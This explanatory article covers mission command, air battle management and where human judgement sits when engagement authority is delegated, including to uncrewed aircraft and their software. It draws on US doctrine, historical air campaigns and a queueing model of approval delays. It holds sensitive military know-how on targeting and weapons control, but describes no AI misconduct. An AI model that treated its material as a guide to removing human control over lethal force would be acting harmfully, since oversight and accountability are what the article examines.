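# Mission command and uncrewed aircraft: where human judgement sits in a decentralised air battle

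## What are mission command, air battle management and human oversight?

Mission command is a way of leading armed forces in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Air battle management is the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. It involves sharing a picture of who is where, assigning targets, keeping friendly forces apart, and passing on or granting permission to engage. Human oversight is the ability of informed people to set, check, change and stop what a system does, and to answer for it. Mission command began in nineteenth-century armies, and air battle management developed alongside radar and radio. Oversight became pressing for air forces once software could fly an aircraft and recommend a target. The three now overlap because air forces are buying uncrewed aircraft (those with no one aboard, also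 called drones) while moving decisions from central headquarters to lower levels of command.

### Command, control and orders

US joint definitions distinguish between command and control, though military writers often use the terms together. Command is the authority a commander lawfully holds over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is authority that may be less than full command and may cover only part of another organisation's activities. For example, an air commander who borrows Navy fighters for a campaign usually has enough control to send them on missions, but does not become their commander in other respects.

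The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower think tank, defines command more simply as the authority to tell someone what to do, and control as the act of telling them. This is close to how aircrew talk, but current doctrine uses "control" differently. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), "control" refers to authority, and a radar aircraft directing fighters is doing battle management. The distinction matters because "distributed control" means giving subordinate commanders the authority to plan and run operations, which has little to do with where the radar operators sit.

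The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) traces mission command to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, and to his *Weisungen*, roughly "instructions". Moltke thought war had become too confused for detailed orders from the centre, so he set out an overall intent and let subordinate commanders choose how to carry it out. This is the Air Force's own one-paragraph account of the doctrine's origins, and it omits most of the century between Moltke and the US services' adoption of the approach. The other US services adopted it before the Air Force did.

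Commander's intent is a statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. It leaves out the method and, ideally, anything subordinates can work out for themselves. The shortest example in the 2023 publication is the three-word instruction "go help Americans", given after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb, who had seven special-operations helicopters on the US east coast. His crews flew rescue and medical teams to New York and the Pentagon for a week without asking for further instructions. This was an easy case because everyone could see what help meant and nobody had to decide whether to shoot.

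A mission-type order conveys intent by telling a subordinate what to achieve and why, but not how. The Air Force treats it as a technique for writing orders, not a separate class of order. In *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, Mulgund, then an adviser to the Air Force's operations staff, lists what such an order should cover, including the area of operations, targeting priorities, acceptable risks, a communications plan, and any authorities that take effect only under stated conditions. He adds a limit that supporters of these orders tend to overlook: they work best when their planning assumptions are likely to stay true.

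The air tasking order looks like the opposite of mission command. It assigns aircraft to missions, targets and times across a theatre, and each squadron learns from its part what to fly, when and where. The order is produced, normally daily, by the air operations centre, the headquarters from which an air commander runs the theatre's air war.

In practice, a commander who receives a mission-type order can carry it out by issuing a detailed one. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US air headquarters for the campaign gave a mission-type order to the 7440th Composite Wing, based at Incirlik in Turkey under Brigadier General Lee Downer. He was to open a second front by attacking Iraq's northern air bases, tying down ground forces near the Turkish border, and striking nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in the north. The headquarters left the method to him, though it kept authority over his plans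 and occasionally gave him a specific task. Downer's wing had the planning staff to write its own air tasking order, the detailed schedule that the headquarters would otherwise have written. It planned its attacks four to seven days ahead and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day in two or three waves.

### The change of 2021

For decades the US Air Force summed up its approach as "centralized control, decentralized execution". Mulgund traces centralized control to the Second World War, when airmen feared that splitting aircraft among separate chains of command would weaken their effect. Decentralized execution came later, to let crews respond to local conditions.

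In 2021 General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force, signed a new edition of the service's basic doctrine, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1*. The service's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution* reports that the new edition cut the doctrine from 141 pages to 16 and changed the tenet to "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". The new edition also made mission command the service's stated approach.

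Under centralised command, one senior airman, the air component commander, remains responsible for the whole theatre's air effort, sets priorities, allocates aircraft and decides which authorities to delegate. Under distributed control, that commander delegates specified planning and control authorities to subordinate commanders, such as the commander of a wing at a dispersed base. Decentralised execution is narrower and lets people carrying out a mission adapt their tasks while acting on a superior's authority. The officer who leads a large strike formation is called the "mission commander", but does not command the units flying in it and cannot change the mission's purpose.

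Part of the motive was that an enemy might cut units off from the air operations centre. Mulgund also complained that the old phrase could not describe an operation that, for example, centralises the theatre plan while giving day-to-day control to scattered wings and holding cyber weapons at a higher level still.

Distributed control has since shifted from sharing out staff work to sharing out the power to decide. Mulgund wrote of delegating planning and coordination "activities". In the 2023 publication, commanders delegate authorities, and execution joins the list. By 2025 a U.S. Air Force publication defined distributed control as delegated authority to run the full cycle of planning, preparing, executing and assessing an operation. But the 2021 tenet does not yet describe how the Air Force fights. The same 2025 publication makes distributed control conditional, keeps central control through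 the air operations centre as the preferred method, and acknowledges that lower headquarters lack the resources to run the process themselves.

*Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1* expands on what the 16 pages covered only briefly. It sets out six principles (clear intent, shared understanding, disciplined initiative, mutual trust, prudent risk, and mission-type orders where appropriate) and five qualities that units need (character, competence, capability, cohesion and capacity). Much of this is exhortation. The more useful part lists what mission command is not. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Mission command gives nobody powers beyond the commander's legal authority. Commanders should not distribute control to a unit that lacks the staff, expertise, resources or communications to exercise it. The approach also does not suit some missions, especially nuclear operations.

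Both texts were still current in mid-2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), dated 20 April, lists the basic doctrine under its original date of 10 March 2021 and the mission command publication under 14 August 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists neither among the six publications released on 1 May, nor among those in progress or next in line.

### What an air battle manager does

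Air battle managers are officers who make real-time decisions about a fight they watch on screens. Paulson's *Air Battle Managers* lists their core functions: orienting the "shooters" (aircraft or missile units that can attack), pairing them with targets, solving problems, speeding up decisions, bringing order, and reporting assessments upwards.

Air battle managers work in several places. The air operations centre is a theatre headquarters that plans and monitors the day's operations, but it does not normally give pilots turn-by-turn directions. Battle managers do that from a control and reporting centre, which is a deployable ground radar and control unit directly under the operations centre, or from a radar aircraft such as the E-3 AWACS, which can do many but not all of the ground unit's tasks. The United States also runs fixed battle control centres in New York, Washington, Alaska and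 Hawaii. It plans another in Georgia to manage air battles for its Middle East command, so battle managers can work on a different continent from the fight.

An air commander may delegate four separate authorities to these units: to identify an aircraft, to commit fighters against it, to engage it, and to control the airspace. Engagement authority is the permission, held by a named person or post, to order or approve an attack on a target. A hypothetical interception of an unknown aircraft approaching a friendly base shows where each authority applies.

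1. The day before, the air operations centre issues the tasking order, the airspace rules and the air defence plan. Fighters have a patrol area and a refuelling aircraft, and the battle managers know which authorities they hold.
2. A radar picks up the aircraft. Operators start a track, which is a continuously updated record of its position, height and speed, and share it over data links.
3. The battle management crew tries to establish what it is, using flight plans, electronic replies from the aircraft, its behaviour and intelligence reports. Whoever holds identification authority then declares it friendly, hostile or still unknown.
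4. The holder of commit authority decides to send fighters. A battle manager compares fuel, weapons and distance, then diverts a patrol or orders aircraft off the ground, and fills the gap they leave.
5. The battle manager gives the pilots the target's bearing, range and height, warns them of other threats, and keeps friendly aircraft and ground-based missiles out of each other's way.
6. The holder of engagement authority permits the attack, or refuses it. If that person is elsewhere, the battle manager passes the request up and the answer down. The pilot fires.
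7. The battle manager judges whether the attack worked, reports it, and sends the fighters to refuel or to the next target.

By the time a pilot launches a missile, other people have identified the target, decided who should intercept it and settled whether anyone may shoot. Where these people sit in the chain of command depends on the situation. The U.S. Air Force notes that the overall air defence commander may delegate engagement authority to the control and reporting centre, and that when identification is difficult, this centre may be the lowest tactical level to hold it. A pilot with a clear shot would then have to wait for permission by radio. That permission may not arrive under contested communications, when an enemy jams, deceives, intercepts or destroys control links. One solution is pre-delegation, in which a commander grants engagement authority in advance, subject to stated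 conditions.

### Three ways to control an uncrewed aircraft

When an aircraft has no pilot on board, someone must still be responsible for the decisions a pilot would have made. It is hard to tell who that is from the word "drone", because the word covers at least three arrangements.

A remotely piloted aircraft has a crew on the ground. The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, has a crew of two, who fly it and operate its sensors over a satellite link, sometimes from another continent. They release its weapons much as they would from a cockpit.

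With other uncrewed aircraft, a person assigns a task, such as searching an area or escorting a formation, and supervises while software works out the flying. The main military example is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft designed to work with crewed fighters under human direction. Engineers separate the software that keeps such an aircraft flying from its mission autonomy. Mission autonomy is the software that turns an assigned task into manoeuvres, sensor use and weapon recommendations, and it raises the questions about judgement.

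In the remaining arrangement, the crew launches the aircraft and exercises no further control. The basic Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone flies to coordinates that its crew loaded before take-off. Israel's Harpy searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source. The last human decision comes at launch in both cases, but the Harpy's crew chooses an area and a type of target rather than a specific location.

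An aircraft can change from one arrangement to another in flight. When a Reaper can no longer exchange data with its controller, a condition called lost link, it follows instructions its crew stored beforehand, and nobody is piloting it during that time.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight is usually described by where a person sits relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system engages without approval, and nobody can intervene. Air forces already command people in roughly the second way. Mulgund describes "command by negation", in which subordinates act as they think best unless a superior forbids it, though a subordinate officer, unlike software, can be held to account.

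Officials do not use the terms consistently. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without publishing it. By their account, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the revision describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and expects a move to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Initiating an action is not the same as approving an attack. Someone who starts a search for targets has initiated something. (Legal definitions of autonomous weapons add their own tests.)

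A more serious problem is that the labels don't specify which decision the human makes. In the earlier example of the unknown aircraft approaching the base, the interceptor could be a CCA. In one arrangement, its software classifies the aircraft as hostile and requests permission to fire. An operator with a few seconds and no other information presses "approve", which counts as having a human in the loop. In another, a battle manager studies the track, checks the flight plans, tries the radio, declares the aircraft hostile and orders the CCA to destroy it. The software then determines when to launch, and nobody confirms the shot or can call it back. Most people would say that the human was out of the loop by then.

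For the risk that the unknown aircraft was an airliner, the battle manager made the decision that mattered, and the operator with the button only approved the software's decision. The operator did at least have a chance to stop the launch if an airliner strayed into the line of fire at the last moment.

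## Why are air forces moving decisions away from central headquarters?

The argument for moving decisions away from a central headquarters rests on three claims. An enemy can attack the headquarters and its links to aircraft. Approval from the centre often takes longer than the opportunity lasts. Subordinates who have the same information as their commander can decide about as well as the commander would. The first two problems also have other remedies, since an air force can move or duplicate a vulnerable headquarters and employ more people to speed up approvals. Delegation makes sense only if subordinates also decide well.

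Hostage and Broadwell (2014) used the formula of centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution in *Resilient Command and Control*, seven years before the doctrine of 2021. They thought an air force might distribute control by choice or because enemy action forced it to.

### Headquarters and links as targets

In *Distributed Control*, Colonel Frederick Coleman (2023), who had commanded the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, describes the US Air Force's control systems as bulky, expensive, vulnerable and bad at sharing data. The centre ran American air campaigns in the Middle East for two decades. In June 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, citing an unnamed senior official and other sources, that Iranian missiles had wrecked the centre early in the US-Israeli war against Iran. The strike hurt nobody, according to *Iran severely damaged US air ops center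 in Qatar*, a summary of the magazine's report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The staff had already moved to Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina and were running the campaign from there.

The episode shows that a fixed headquarters near the enemy is a good target, as Coleman feared. It is weaker evidence for delegating decisions, because central control continued from another continent. But that control depended on long-distance links, which an enemy better equipped than Iran might have cut.

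Links have also failed without an enemy's help. In the 1991 Gulf War, demand overloaded the available satellites, so Navy aircraft had to fly printed copies of the air tasking order to the carriers (Quintero, 2019, *Master and Commander in Joint Air Operations*). Ships may also stop transmitting on purpose, because their transmissions give away their position. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz distributed 86 paper copies of his plan, then left the fighting to his carrier commanders.

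In *The Limited Utility of Mission Type Orders for ACE*, a companion paper on agile combat employment (scattering aircraft among many bases), Coleman (2023) objects to treating communications as either working or dead. He thinks a total loss is very unlikely and expects enough messages to get through by one route or another to tell a wing when to launch and where to meet its tankers. He would therefore keep the central tasking process but spread its staff over several sites as the normal daily way of working, with each site able to take over another's functions. This would protect the headquarters' work while leaving most of its decisions with the air commander.

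### Waiting for permission

Slow approval is a separate problem that arises even when the links work perfectly. During the first six weeks of the 2001 war in Afghanistan, US aircraft reportedly had senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders in their sights at least ten times and lost them while waiting for permission to strike. Quintero, citing a RAND history for the figure, explains that any target with a potential for collateral damage needed approval from US Central Command or higher. Byford's *How Well Do We Understand Air Command and Control?* describes one such case. The operators of an American remotely piloted aircraft found Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, in a convoy leaving Kabul. Neither they nor the naval commander in Bahrain could authorise a strike, and Omar escaped while the request went to Tampa, Florida.

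These accounts include only the opportunities lost through caution. They leave out any strikes on the wrong people that the same delay prevented, and preventing such strikes was a large part of the reason for the rules.

The case for delegating decisions is clearer in air-to-air combat. On 18 June 2017 a US Navy pilot shot down a Syrian Su-22 to protect friendly forces on the ground. The air commander, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, said afterwards that with two aircraft approaching each other at 400 knots each, nobody in the operations centre had time to tell the pilot what to do. Quintero adds that Harrigian had visited the carrier a few days earlier, gone over his guidance with the aircrew and promised to back them.

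### Galey on sharing information and separating decisions

Harrigian's crews knew what he wanted and did not need to ask. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026) wants to design whole air campaigns that way. Major Greg Galey, an air battle manager who teaches at the US Air Command and Staff College, borrows his main idea from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in high-risk technologies. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its steps follow quickly, each depends on the last, and there is little slack, so a small fault can spread through the whole system. A loosely coupled system has slack, and its parts can adapt on their own.

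Galey would couple information tightly and decisions loosely, so that everyone works from the same picture, priorities and statement of intent, and subordinates who have that picture need not wait for permission to act. He thinks commanders have come to assume that because they can watch an engagement, they must decide it. He also blames planners for writing plans full of conditional approvals and exact timings. Any small deviation then seems to threaten the whole plan, so decisions move up the chain of command.

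Borrowing from Perrow raises a problem here, because if tight coupling lets faults spread, a tightly coupled picture will spread a false identification to everyone who relies on it. The picture also travels over the links that an enemy is expected to attack. Galey answers that shared understanding includes intent, constraints and priorities, which people can learn beforehand and remember when the screen goes blank. That helps them know what the commander wants, but not where the enemy is now.

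Galey's first historical case is the Dowding system, the network that Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding's Fighter Command used to defend Britain in 1940. Radar stations detected raids approaching the coast, and ground observers tracked them inland. The network combined these reports into a common picture for the whole command, including the sector stations that controlled fighters in their areas. According to Galey, the sector stations launched and steered the fighters and made engagement decisions without waiting for London.

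Byford, an RAF air commodore, uses the same battle to argue for centralised execution. Controllers at group and sector headquarters chose which squadrons to send, when they took off, their height and position, and whether to engage. Pilots decided only the last stage, once they had seen the enemy and been cleared to attack. The two accounts differ because Galey compares the controllers' role with that of Dowding's headquarters, which had passed decisions down to them, while Byford compares it with that of the pilots, whose decisions had moved up to them.

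Dowding's despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), printed in The Gazette, supports both delegation and central control. He says that he devolved tactical control to the groups, though his headquarters normally laid down the methods. In intense fighting there was no time for consultation, and Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park of No. 11 Group acted from day to day on his own initiative. But Dowding also complains about "free-lance" anti-aircraft guns, which belonged to mobile army units and whose positions he often did not know. He could not warn their crews of approaching raiders or of British fighters nearby, and he concluded that the air defence authorities should control the fire of every gun in the system. Delegation also left open who could use whose aircraft. Park regarded squadrons from neighbouring No. 12 Group as reinforcements he could call on, while its commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory,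 wanted them to fight over Park's area in their own right, and Dowding did not rule between them.

Byford's rule is that whoever has the best information should have authority. In 1940 the controllers had the best information because, unlike the pilots, they could see whether a raid was a feint. For bombers over Germany, the aircraft captain had it, because headquarters had no useful current information once a raid had crossed the coast.

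Galey's remaining three cases are offensive. In Operation Overlord, the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944, staffs planned the air campaign centrally, and the tactical air commands then redirected fighter-bombers as German forces moved. In Vietnam, controllers aboard transport aircraft sent strike aircraft towards new targets and left forward controllers and strike leaders to carry out the attacks. In the 1991 Gulf War, airborne controllers moved sorties between supporting ground troops and attacking enemy forces further back. All three cases show that people near the fight can reassign aircraft quickly. Galey does not describe the enemy cutting communications links in any of them, so they provide little evidence of how well his design would work under jamming.

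### Mission-type orders when the links work

Kimmelman and Cantrell (2025) argue in *Macro-Management in the Air Component* that a war against a comparable power would produce more problems, faster, than any one headquarters could handle, even if it were undamaged and fully staffed and had flawless communications. Most advocates of delegation treat it as insurance against lost communications, which Kimmelman and Cantrell think is too narrow. Both are retired US Air Force colonels who advise a training programme that works with every American air component, the air headquarters for a region or theatre.

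At dozens of events between 2023 and 2025, the programme's advisers found that staffs discussed mission-type orders, if at all, as something for a temporary outage. The staffs wrote tasking orders to cover several days, or contingency orders that would lapse when the links came back. They rarely practised distributed control even in exercises, so many wing commanders might first try it in a war. The advisers give no counts or comparison of results, and they favour the practice they found missing, but they were in a position to see what the staffs did.

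Kimmelman and Cantrell would combine detailed and broad orders. Detailed tasking suits the opening of a campaign, when aircraft have to arrive together in strength. Broader orders could follow once an air force has won air superiority, especially for supporting ground troops or for a long effort to isolate part of the battlefield. They recommend orders of three to five pages that name the unit making the main effort, so that other units know whom to help when circumstances change. Commanders would agree in peacetime which authorities pass to subordinates and under what conditions. They also want commanders to forgive mistakes made through initiative, which would be hard in a service whose members sometimes call it a "one-mistake Air Force".

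### A queue for permission

A busy headquarters can become slow even when nobody works badly, as a simple queueing model shows. Suppose one cell approves strike requests, which arrive at random, and handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Handling times vary but average five minutes, so the cell can clear 12 requests an hour. The standard model assumes that these times follow an exponential distribution. If the cell can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours, provided that λ is smaller than μ.

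| Arrangement | Requests an hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| One cell clearing 12 an hour | 6 | 10 minutes |
| The same cell | 11 | 60 minutes |
| Four such cells in different places, each taking a quarter of the requests | 11 | About 6.5 minutes |
| Four such teams in one headquarters, sharing one queue | 11 | About 5 minutes |
| The original cell's staff split four ways, each part clearing 3 an hour | 11 | 4 hours |

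At 11 requests an hour, the cell can still keep up on average, but it has so little spare time that a chance cluster of requests creates a backlog that takes hours to clear. The average request takes 60 minutes, 55 of them spent waiting. At 12 or more requests an hour, the queue grows without limit.

The four cells cut the time from 60 minutes to 6.5 because they have four times the staff. The same four teams would do slightly better in one building, where no team would sit idle while another had a backlog. Dividing the original staff among four places would give very poor results. The arithmetic therefore supports having more people with authority to approve, but dispersing them needs other reasons, such as surviving an attack, knowing the local situation or doing without a long link. Staffing is the weak point, since Kimmelman and Cantrell accept that wing staffs will be small, and Coleman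 notes that the Air Force changed its doctrine without receiving extra money to carry it out.

The model also leaves out much of what a headquarters is for. Two separate cells may approve attacks on the same missile launcher, wasting weapons and perhaps sending two formations into the same airspace. Each cell answers requests in order, so one may commit the last available tanker to a minor target shortly before a neighbour needs it for an urgent one. The load may also be uneven. If nine of the 11 requests fall in one cell's area, the average there rises to 20 minutes while the other cells have little to do. The model also gives wrong answers the same value as right ones.

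### What a central commander does better

Coleman's main objection to replacing the tasking process with mission-type orders is that aircraft are always scarce and seldom work alone. A bomber flying from the United States to the Gulf needs tankers, radar aircraft, electronic warfare support and fighters, and these may belong to several units.

Coleman bases his case on an experiment in 2019 and 2020, when the US air headquarters for the Middle East let its subordinate command in Afghanistan plan its own air operations. The command informed the operations centre at Al Udeid of its plan, and the centre copied the missions into the daily tasking order. Conditions were ideal because the command had its own fighters, tankers and surveillance aircraft, a capable planning staff and no serious air defences to overcome. The arrangement eased the load at Al Udeid and seemed to make air support more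 responsive. Then tension with Iran rose, the headquarters moved aircraft and staff elsewhere, and the command in Afghanistan could no longer plan for itself. Coleman concludes that mission-type orders lose value as a unit needs more outside support, and a wing scattered across small bases would need a lot.

A single experiment in such easy conditions cannot show how far the rule extends, but the French experience of 1940 is consistent with it. France had assigned its fighter squadrons to individual army formations. Byford writes that some squadrons stayed on the ground because they were on the wrong side of a boundary, while other units fought crucial air battles nearby, occasionally in plain view.

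Crowded airspace adds to the difficulty. In *Evolving C2 for Decisive Air Power*, Brigadier General Mehmet Serkan Dan (2025), a planner at NATO's Allied Air Command, supports distributed control and would let subordinate headquarters produce their own tasking orders, which Coleman would not allow. But Dan also warns that several control centres are harder to synchronise than one, and that poor coordination risks attacks on friendly forces. He thinks shared understanding is not enough for large mixed formations, which need precise timing and therefore communications that work at least some of the time.

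Political risk can justify central control even when it slows decisions. In the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969 and 1970, Soviet advisers often flew the Egyptian aircraft, and the head of the Israeli air force personally controlled engagements from his bunker. Western governments keep the decision to shoot down a hijacked airliner at the highest level for similar reasons. US joint doctrine from 2014, which Quintero quotes to criticise, says that highly sensitive strikes generally require more detailed planning and centralised control.

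Central headquarters sometimes has better information than the pilots at the scene. Over Libya in 2011, Typhoon pilots were convinced they could see government forces attacking civilians, and asked permission to engage. The operations centre refused because it had credible intelligence from people on the ground that no government forces were there. Two rebel groups had in fact attacked each other by mistake. Byford cites the case as a warning against assuming that the person looking at the target understands it best.

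Galey would make commanders justify keeping a decision rather than delegating it, except where the decision carries a high risk of escalation, involves extremely scarce aircraft or has irreversible strategic consequences. This is a sensible default, but in a war between nuclear powers with too few tankers, the exceptions could cover a large share of the important missions. Galey recognises this danger and asks planners to keep the list of exceptions short.

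### Do the cases support delegation to software?

Distributing decisions requires more people, so Coleman wants software to take over laborious planning and data handling. He expects that battle management will always need human decisions. Handing those decisions to an uncrewed aircraft would be a different step, and the historical cases give it mixed support.

The points about speed and vulnerable links apply to software as much as to people. An uncrewed aircraft that loses contact must do something, and a computer can respond faster than a distant headquarters. The claim that subordinates will decide well is harder to apply to software. Park, the tactical air commanders in Normandy and the controllers over Vietnam were trained people who could notice that an order no longer made sense. Galey writes of "distributed human judgment", and he argues for trusting subordinates because they see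 the problem as their commander does and can anticipate what he would want.

Evidence about Park cannot show whether software can do the same. Much of that trust also came from talking. Dowding and Park discussed matters when they could, and Harrigian went to the carrier to explain himself. With software, commanders would have to rely on testing and on limits set in advance, and both would need to cover the situations that a person could have asked about.

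## Which parts of a targeting decision can be delegated, and to whom?

Limits set in advance can replace some of the decisions in an attack more easily than others. Somebody has to choose the objective, find and identify a target, declare it hostile, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, approve its release, and call off the attack if circumstances change. Different people usually make these decisions, sometimes days apart. A commander who "delegates the strike" may be handing over just one of these decisions or nearly all of them.

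### Who normally decides

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sorts targets by the time available, which in air defence depends on when the enemy chooses to attack. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staffs can include in a plan or an air tasking order. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late for the order and planned targets whose circumstances have changed.

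The table shows who usually makes each decision in American practice, though commanders can reassign decisions. The joint force commander commands all the services' forces in an operation.

| Decision | Planned strike | Target that appears during a mission | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Joint force commander, who also approves the target list | Joint force commander, who ranks kinds of target beforehand | Air defence commander, who ranks what to protect |
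| Finding and identifying | Intelligence staff; the crew checks on arrival | Operations centre staff, a radar aircraft or the strike crew | Radar operators and the holder of identification authority |
| Declaring it hostile | Targeting staff, when they validate the target | Operations centre, or the control unit it has delegated to | Holder of identification authority |
| Estimating civilian harm | Targeting staff; a commander accepts the risk | Operations centre staff, in less time | Mostly planners, through air corridors and identification criteria |
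| Choosing a weapon | Targeting staff | Operations centre staff, from what is airborne or on alert | Battle manager or missile crew |
| Approving release | Strike crew, under authority passed down with the tasking order | Operations centre or its delegate, sometimes the crew | Whichever level holds engagement authority, down to the pilot or battery |
| Aborting | Crew, or a superior who can reach them | Crew, controller or operations centre | Pilot, missile crew or a superior who can reach them |

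Planned strikes leave the crew little to decide, even though it normally holds engagement authority. By the time the air commander passes that authority down, staff have checked the target against the law of war and a list of places nobody may strike, and have chosen the weapon. The crew's unit rechecks details such as coordinates, fuse settings and the risk to people nearby. In the air, the crew mostly has to decide whether this is the right place and whether anything has changed.

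When a target appears mid-mission, staff may have to do the same work in minutes. They save time by doing several steps at once, and give less thought to fuses, the direction of attack and escorts. If they lose track of the target, they may have to identify it again.

The U.S. Air Force wants engagement authority for these targets to go to the control unit that has the best information and can talk directly to the crews. The first condition is close to Byford's rule that authority should follow information. If the joint force commander delegates authority over urgent targets to the air commander, the air commander can pass it to the director of the operations centre or to its chief of combat operations. A crew may still need clearance from a radar aircraft or a forward air controller. Alternatively, the operations centre can pass authority to the crew with a list of criteria to meet before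 releasing a weapon. For some sensitive targets, approval must come from above the joint force commander.

Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, note that NATO procedures already let commanders delegate some battle management tasks to the crews of radar aircraft and even fighters, but only for air defence. One likely reason is that air defence leaves crews less to decide. The objective is already fixed, an aircraft's approach is some evidence that it is hostile, and the danger to civilians depends largely on whether the aircraft is an airliner and what lies beneath it.

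Aborting is the easiest decision to share. It must be clear who can approve firing, but several people can have the power to stop an attack without getting in each other's way. However, a mistaken abort may let a bomber through. How late an attack can be stopped also depends on the weapon. An unguided bomb cannot be recalled after release, but a missile can sometimes be destroyed in flight. In US air defence, an order to "hold fire" includes destroying missiles already in flight if possible, while "cease fire" lets them continue.

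### Rules, criteria and zones

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when forces may fight and within what limits. They combine law, national policy and the needs of the mission, so they can be stricter than the law requires. They leave a good deal to judgement. A rule may let a pilot fire on an aircraft that shows hostile intent, but the pilot has to decide whether a sudden turn towards a ship shows that intent.

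Withholding engagement authority does not remove the right of self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine treats as part of all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. That right may not extend to defending others, and the special instructions issued to crews normally specify whether it does. The right is harder to apply to uncrewed aircraft because nobody is aboard to defend. A commander who wants an uncrewed aircraft to shoot back would do better to grant that permission explicitly than to assume that a pilot's right applies to it.

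Identification criteria narrow the judgement by specifying what evidence is enough. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether a contact is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of aircraft or vehicle it is, and, when possible, what it intends to do. Operators can identify a contact by sight, radio emissions, coded electronic replies and features of the radar return. These methods are good at establishing type, but intent is harder to establish because a bomber and a lost transport can fly the same course.

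Weapons control status determines what a unit may do about aircraft it has not identified. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not identified as friendly.

Suppose a missile battery sees 20 aircraft. It has identified 12 as hostile and three as friendly. Of the five unknowns, one is hostile and four are friendly aircraft with faulty equipment. Under weapons tight, the battery may attack only the 12 identified as hostile, so one enemy gets through. Under weapons free, it may also attack the five unknowns, including the four friendly aircraft. The commander who sets the status therefore chooses which mistake to risk without seeing any of the aircraft. Jamming makes the choice worse because it can stop friendly aircraft from identifying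 themselves during a heavy attack, when weapons free is tempting.

Engagement zones limit discretion by location. An air defence commander may reserve one block of airspace for fighters and another for surface-to-air missiles, so that missile crews do not have to pick out friendly fighters among the attackers. If fighters and missiles share a zone, they need much better identification and coordination. For attacks on ground targets, planners can set up "kill boxes", areas in which aircraft may strike without further coordination with the commander who established them. Crews must still identify their targets and follow the rules of engagement.

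Loosening one of these controls can be reasonable if another is tight. A weapons-free order over empty sea for 20 minutes may endanger fewer people than a weapons-tight order near a busy airport all day.

### Authorities that wait for an event

Kimmelman and Cantrell divide delegation into standing and conditions-based forms, and their case for mission-type orders depends on agreeing early who holds which authorities. Their example of standing delegation is the regional or sector air defence command, which has its own air picture and weapons and defends its area every day on behalf of the overall air defence commander. They say US air forces in the Pacific and North America use such commands effectively.

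Conditions-based authority takes effect only when a stated event occurs. The joint force commander normally approves it after repeated discussions in peacetime and during exercises. Kimmelman and Cantrell suggest practising it in drills where units find and track a real adversary's forces and plan attacks on them without firing. A subordinate could then decide whether the conditions for a strike were met, and the commander could check whether they both understood the conditions the same way.

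In Dan's two examples for NATO, one subordinate centre could approve dynamic targets within a region under authority agreed beforehand, and another could lead air and missile defence for its sector if the main operations centre could no longer function. He wants clear procedures for handing functions over and a check that the receiving centre has the staff and equipment to perform them.

If a power failure silences the main centre for ten minutes, a subordinate may assume command while the centre's staff still believe they hold it. The condition for handover therefore needs to be one that both sides can recognise, such as three missed radio checks at known times, and it needs a rule for handing authority back. "If communications are degraded" is too vague for both sides to recognise and includes no rule for returning authority.

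### When a battery is on its own

Air defence units have had a procedure for lost contact for decades. In US doctrine, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement under centralised control. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors engagements and intervenes mainly to protect friendly aircraft or prevent two units from wasting missiles on the same target. A unit that loses all communication with higher levels switches to "autonomous operation", which here does not refer to artificial intelligence. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets.

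This is a large transfer of authority, but the rules of engagement and identification criteria still apply, and the battery may have only its own radar left to apply them with. Its orders also need to state which weapons control status applies after contact is lost. Keeping the last one received can be dangerous. A headquarters might declare weapons free at noon because no friendly aircraft will be in the area for an hour. If the battery loses contact at ten past twelve, it needs to know that the permission ends at one o'clock, when friendly aircraft return. An expiry time is easy to add to the order, although it may later leave the battery unable to fire at unidentified attackers.

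### A junior officer and a computer

Giving that authority to a lieutenant differs from giving it to software, even if the written conditions are identical. A lieutenant can question an unclear condition or refuse to fire, and a court can try him for what he does. Software can only apply conditions based on what its sensors can measure. Someone has to define "shows hostile intent" as a combination of speed, height, heading and emissions, and choose the values.

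Those choices are human judgements too. An engineer decides how closely a radar return must match the stored example, testers decide how many errors to tolerate, and a commander decides where and when to use the result. People therefore still make decisions about force, but earlier, and often without knowing which aircraft or vehicle the decision will affect. They also keep a duty of care. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that Pentagon policy requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

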